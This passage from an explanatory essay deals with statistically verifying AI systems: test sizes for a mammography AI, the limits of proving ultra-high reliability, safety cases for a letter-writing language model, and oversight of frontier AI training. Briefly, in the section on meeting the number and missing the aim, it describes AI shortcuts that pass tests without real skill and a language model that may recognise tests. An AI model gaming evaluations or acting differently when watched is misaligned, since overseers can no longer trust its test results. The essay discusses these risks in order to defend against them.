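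A test that allows one failure has to be longer. The chance of passing is now the chance of no failures plus the chance of exactly one:

**0.95^n + n × 0.05 × 0.95^(n − 1)**

This falls to 5% at 93 cases. The same calculation gives the other figures in the table, all at 95% confidence.

| Success rate to support | Cases if none may fail | Cases if one may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
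| 98% | 149 | 236 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The hospital has to choose the length of the test before it starts. If it planned 59 cases, saw one failure and then extended the test to 93, an AI with a success rate of 95% would have two chances to pass, and its total chance of passing would be about 7.5% instead of 5%. If the hospital ran the whole 59-case test ten times, the same AI would have a 39% chance of passing at least once, which is why the requirement does not allow a second attempt with the same version.

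Short tests also fail good products. An AI whose clearances are correct 97% of the time is good enough for the radiologist, but it has only a 17% chance of getting through 59 cases without an error. Even at 99%, its chance is 55%. If the hospital uses four makes of machine, an AI that is 99% correct on all of them has only a 9% chance of passing all four 59-case tests. A test of about 630 cases that allows up to 22 failures would give the 97% AI about an 80% chance of passing, and an AI below 95% less than a 5% chance. A provider that is confident in its product might gladly pay for the longer test.

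The hospital must also screen far more than 59 women to get the 59 cases. If the AI clears 40% of the women a radiologist wants to recall, the hospital needs about 148 such women to get 59 clearances. If radiologists recall 5% of the women they screen, finding those 148 takes about 3,000 screenings for each make of machine. Supporting a rate of 99.9% would take about 150,000 screenings, more than Kelly and colleagues had in their study of Google's AI.

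All these figures assume that the cases are independent and resemble the AI's future work. Four images of one woman count as one case, because whatever misleads the AI in one image may mislead it in the others.

The formula also shows why a hospital can't establish a provider's honesty by counting how many faults it reports on time. To support the claim that a provider reports at least 95% of its faults on time, the hospital would need 59 faults, all reported within a week. Having that many faults would be a more serious problem than poor reporting. The requirement therefore makes the provider pay for hidden faults, which gives it a reason to report even the first one.

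### Failures too rare to count

If no test case fails, the number of cases needed to verify a permitted failure rate is roughly three divided by that rate. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to write discharge letters and wants it to reveal another patient's records in fewer than one letter in a million. The hospital would have to check about 3 million letters without finding a leak, which would take 60 years if it sends 50,000 letters a year.

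Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before hospitals did. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers running one copy would wait, on average, about 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

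Fixing faults as they appear doesn't make the wait practical. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment in which researchers removed faults from several programs one by one. For one program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required reliability, and that the last alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Their calculation depends on how often a system receives new inputs. Flight software may receive ten a second, each a new chance to fail, while a mammography AI receives one set of images per woman. A computer can also process stored mammograms much faster than a hospital can screen women. The hospital's difficulty is finding enough women whose true condition it knows.

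Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with a different argument. If a program has run for some time without failing, and the tester had no earlier opinion of it, it has an even chance of running that long again without failing. Engineers would therefore have to observe a billion hours of failure-free operation to have an even chance of a billion more.

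Other evidence, such as a company's track record, is of limited help. Suppose a company has used the same method to develop eight products, all of which turned out to be reliable enough. Littlewood and Strigini's formula, which Jøsang and Ismail also use for traders, gives a probability of 9/10 that the next product will be reliable enough too. Although the company's record is good, that probability is far too low to support a claim about one failure in a billion.

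An airline could reasonably want a target as extreme as one failure in a billion hours, although no test could show that its aircraft met it. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even this rate would mean about a 10% chance of at least one failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

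Computers have become much faster since then, so engineers can run far more simulated tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited the subject and found that their basic message still held. Faster testing shifts the doubt from the number of tests to their validity. If a hospital tested its letter-writing model on 3 million invented patients, it would have to ask whether they resembled real ones and whether its leak-detection program could recognise every leak.

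They also corrected readers who thought they had set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone could demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible. When testing can't show that a system meets a target, they suggest that society can openly accept a lower target, as a political decision about risk. For the hospital, this would mean telling patients that it has evidence for one leak in 50,000 letters, and letting them or their representatives decide whether that is enough.

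### Proving a narrow property

Formal verification doesn't depend on the number of test cases, but someone has to state exactly what the proof should show. Nobody can state exactly what every cancer looks like on a mammogram, so nobody can prove that an AI will find them all. But the software around the AI has simpler duties. Engineers could try to prove that:

- the program never displays a clearance for an image from a make of machine that has not passed the test
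- the program always records the AI's version alongside its score
- the program that supplies records to a letter-writing model only ever supplies those of the current patient

For the last property, a proof can replace an impossible test. If the language model has no other source of patients' records, including its training data, the hospital needs a proof about a small program instead of a test of 3 million letters from a large, unpredictable model.

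Littlewood and Strigini identify two weaknesses in formal proof as evidence. The first is that the proof may contain a mistake. Engineers could in principle estimate how often that happens, but in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini were disappointed that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. The second weakness, which they considered more fundamental, is that a proof applies only to a formal description of the software and its surroundings. If a clerk has saved two patients' records under the same number, the program can supply both without contradicting the proof, so the hospital would have to check its records as well as the mathematics.

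### Arguing that a system is safe

A safety case combines different kinds of evidence into one argument. For the letter-writing model, the main claim might be that its letters will not reveal another patient's records. The hospital would support this with smaller claims, each with its own evidence.

| Smaller claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The record program supplies only the current patient's records | A mathematical proof |
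| The model has no other way to reach patients' records | An inspection of the network, and attempts by hired attackers |
| The model did not learn other patients' details in training | The developer's account of its training data, and attempts to extract such details |
| Staff would notice a leak and stop the system | A drill with a planted leak |

A critic can dispute any row, or argue that the rows together do not establish the main claim. For example, a critic might point out that a doctor could paste another patient's details into the model by hand. The hospital would then have to add a safeguard or narrow its claim.

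The argument itself may also be wrong. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) holds that people can rarely be certain of a safety claim, so expert judgement will remain part of safety cases. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that the chance of a leak is at most one in a million per letter, but has no idea how large it is if she is wrong. In the worst case, every letter would then leak, so she can safely conclude only that the chance of a leak is no more than about 1%. To support a much lower figure, the hospital would have to reduce her doubt about the argument, because improving the one-in-a-million estimate would make almost no difference.

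In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), for example, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run, in which a model is rewarded for some behaviour, on a frontier model, one of the most capable models. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". It conceded that such cases are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

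The September guidelines also cover who checks and what happens after a failure. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (杨, 2026), several senior executives should review each safety case, and any one of them should be able to veto the training run. If nobody acknowledges a serious safety alert in time, training should pause automatically. OpenAI also wants the executives in charge of a run to answer for its safety case in their performance reviews, which gives them a personal reason to comply.

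OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the company's safeguards from training to release. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before OpenAI's staff can use it in their ordinary work, and again before release. The reviewers evaluate the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short of the company's standard, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

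Two other fields have at least partial answers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how four outside groups have begun to evaluate the company's models and safeguards under rules that cover conflicts of interest. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI reassesses its model reports at least every six months and revises them when a model's capabilities change.

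OpenAI still decides how much evidence is enough. An internal advisory group may examine each decision and a board committee oversees the process, but both are part of OpenAI, which wants to release the model. The mammography requirement avoids this problem by fixing the pass mark in advance and having an assessor whom the provider doesn't pay do the counting. A safety case for a frontier model is harder to judge this way because it contains no single number to compare with a limit. An outside assessor would need the power to reject the argument as a whole.

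### Meeting the number and missing the aim

One objection to precise requirements is that they show a provider exactly what it can neglect. Without the rule that the AI must clear at least 40% of the women, a provider could set it to clear only the two or three most obviously healthy in every hundred. All 59 clearances might then be correct, but the hospital would gain almost nothing.

An AI can also miss the aim without anyone intending it. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite research showing that AI systems that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays can achieve high accuracy through "shortcuts", using details unrelated to the disease. A mammography AI might similarly learn to recognise the machine that a hospital uses for women with symptoms. It would then do well in that hospital's tests but badly elsewhere.

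A vague requirement doesn't protect against either problem. A provider that must be "suitably accurate" will naturally choose a measure on which its product does well. With a precise requirement, a critic can at least see what is missing and propose a fix. The hospital can pair measures so that cheating on one worsens the result on the other, as it did with the 95% and the 40%. It can count cancers instead of agreement with radiologists, and test each make of machine separately so that recognising the machine doesn't help. The assessor can use new cases every time and, for a language model that may recognise tests, also sample its real work.

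But these repairs only work against tricks somebody has already thought of. A provider that studies the requirement for two years may find another. The hospital should keep giving follow-up tests to a random sample of the women the AI clears, even after the AI meets the requirement, and revise the requirement whenever it expires.

### Trust as a moral relationship

Another objection is that no list of fields can capture what trust is. In *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) describe trust as a relationship between people, in which one side accepts being vulnerable and the other owes it honesty, commitment and respect. They criticise the EU's guidelines and similar frameworks for treating trust as a property that engineers can build into a system and auditors can certify. They argue that trust can't be reduced to a calculated risk or a probability, and that meeting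 a standard does not make a system trustworthy.

Amugongo and colleagues draw on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become persons through their relationships with others. Developers who followed Ubuntu would work with a community for years and involve it throughout a system's life, instead of consulting it once. They also argue that people may have good reason to distrust an AI that meets every principle if institutions have spied on them or discriminated against them. For example, if a hospital has often dismissed the symptoms of women from one community, those women could reasonably stay away from its AI screening programme even if the AI passes all its tests.

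A defender of the requirement can accept much of this. The requirement concerns whether the AI deserves a radiologist's trust for one task, and the hospital cannot use it to demand anyone's trust. The defender can add that a good relationship is no substitute for a test. The woman who practised as a psychiatrist without any qualification may have made her patients feel respected and cared for. Amugongo and colleagues could answer that she violated the relationship by lying, but her patients could not have discovered the lie from the relationship alone, so someone had to check her qualifications.

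The two approaches can also support each other. Amugongo and colleagues want to adapt existing tools because they think replacing them all is infeasible. They ask developers to record whom they consulted and how those people's values affected the system. The hospital could keep such a record when it decides how much worse a delayed treatment is than a needless recall. If local women helped to choose the figure of 19, the hospital could publish who took part, what they said and how it reached the number.

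An inspector could confirm that the meetings took place and that the women's answers changed the requirement. The inspector would find it harder to verify that the hospital listened to them with respect, because a hospital could hold the same meetings and keep the same records just to satisfy the inspector. The women who took part could judge that better than the inspector.

### What remains a judgement

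The 19 would still be a value judgement however many women the hospital consulted, because studying mammograms cannot show how bad a delay is compared with a false alarm. People who weigh these harms differently need different pass marks. The hospital can average their views, use the most cautious view or let each patient choose, but each method favours some people over others.

The 95% confidence level is a choice too. At 99%, the hospital would need 90 cases without a failure instead of 59. A higher level better protects patients from a bad AI, but also makes a good one more likely to fail, unless the provider or the hospital pays for a longer test. The choice depends on whether it is worse to accept a bad AI or reject a good one, and the provider and the patients have opposite interests in it.

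Someone also has to judge whether the 59 women resemble the next woman, because nobody knows every feature that might matter. Abeywickrama and colleagues note that no system can satisfy every definition of fairness, so someone has to judge which one to use. An inspector who finds that the AI meets the chosen definition has not shown that the choice was right.

The hospital must also judge the provider's character on matters the contract doesn't cover. According to Abeywickrama and colleagues, most software failures come from mistakes in how people design, deploy and manage a system. Having to pay for hidden faults gives the provider a reason to report the faults it has found, but the provider can also avoid paying by not looking for any. The hospital could require regular searches and inspect the records, but it would still have to decide whether the provider's engineers were trying to find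 faults or only filling in the forms.
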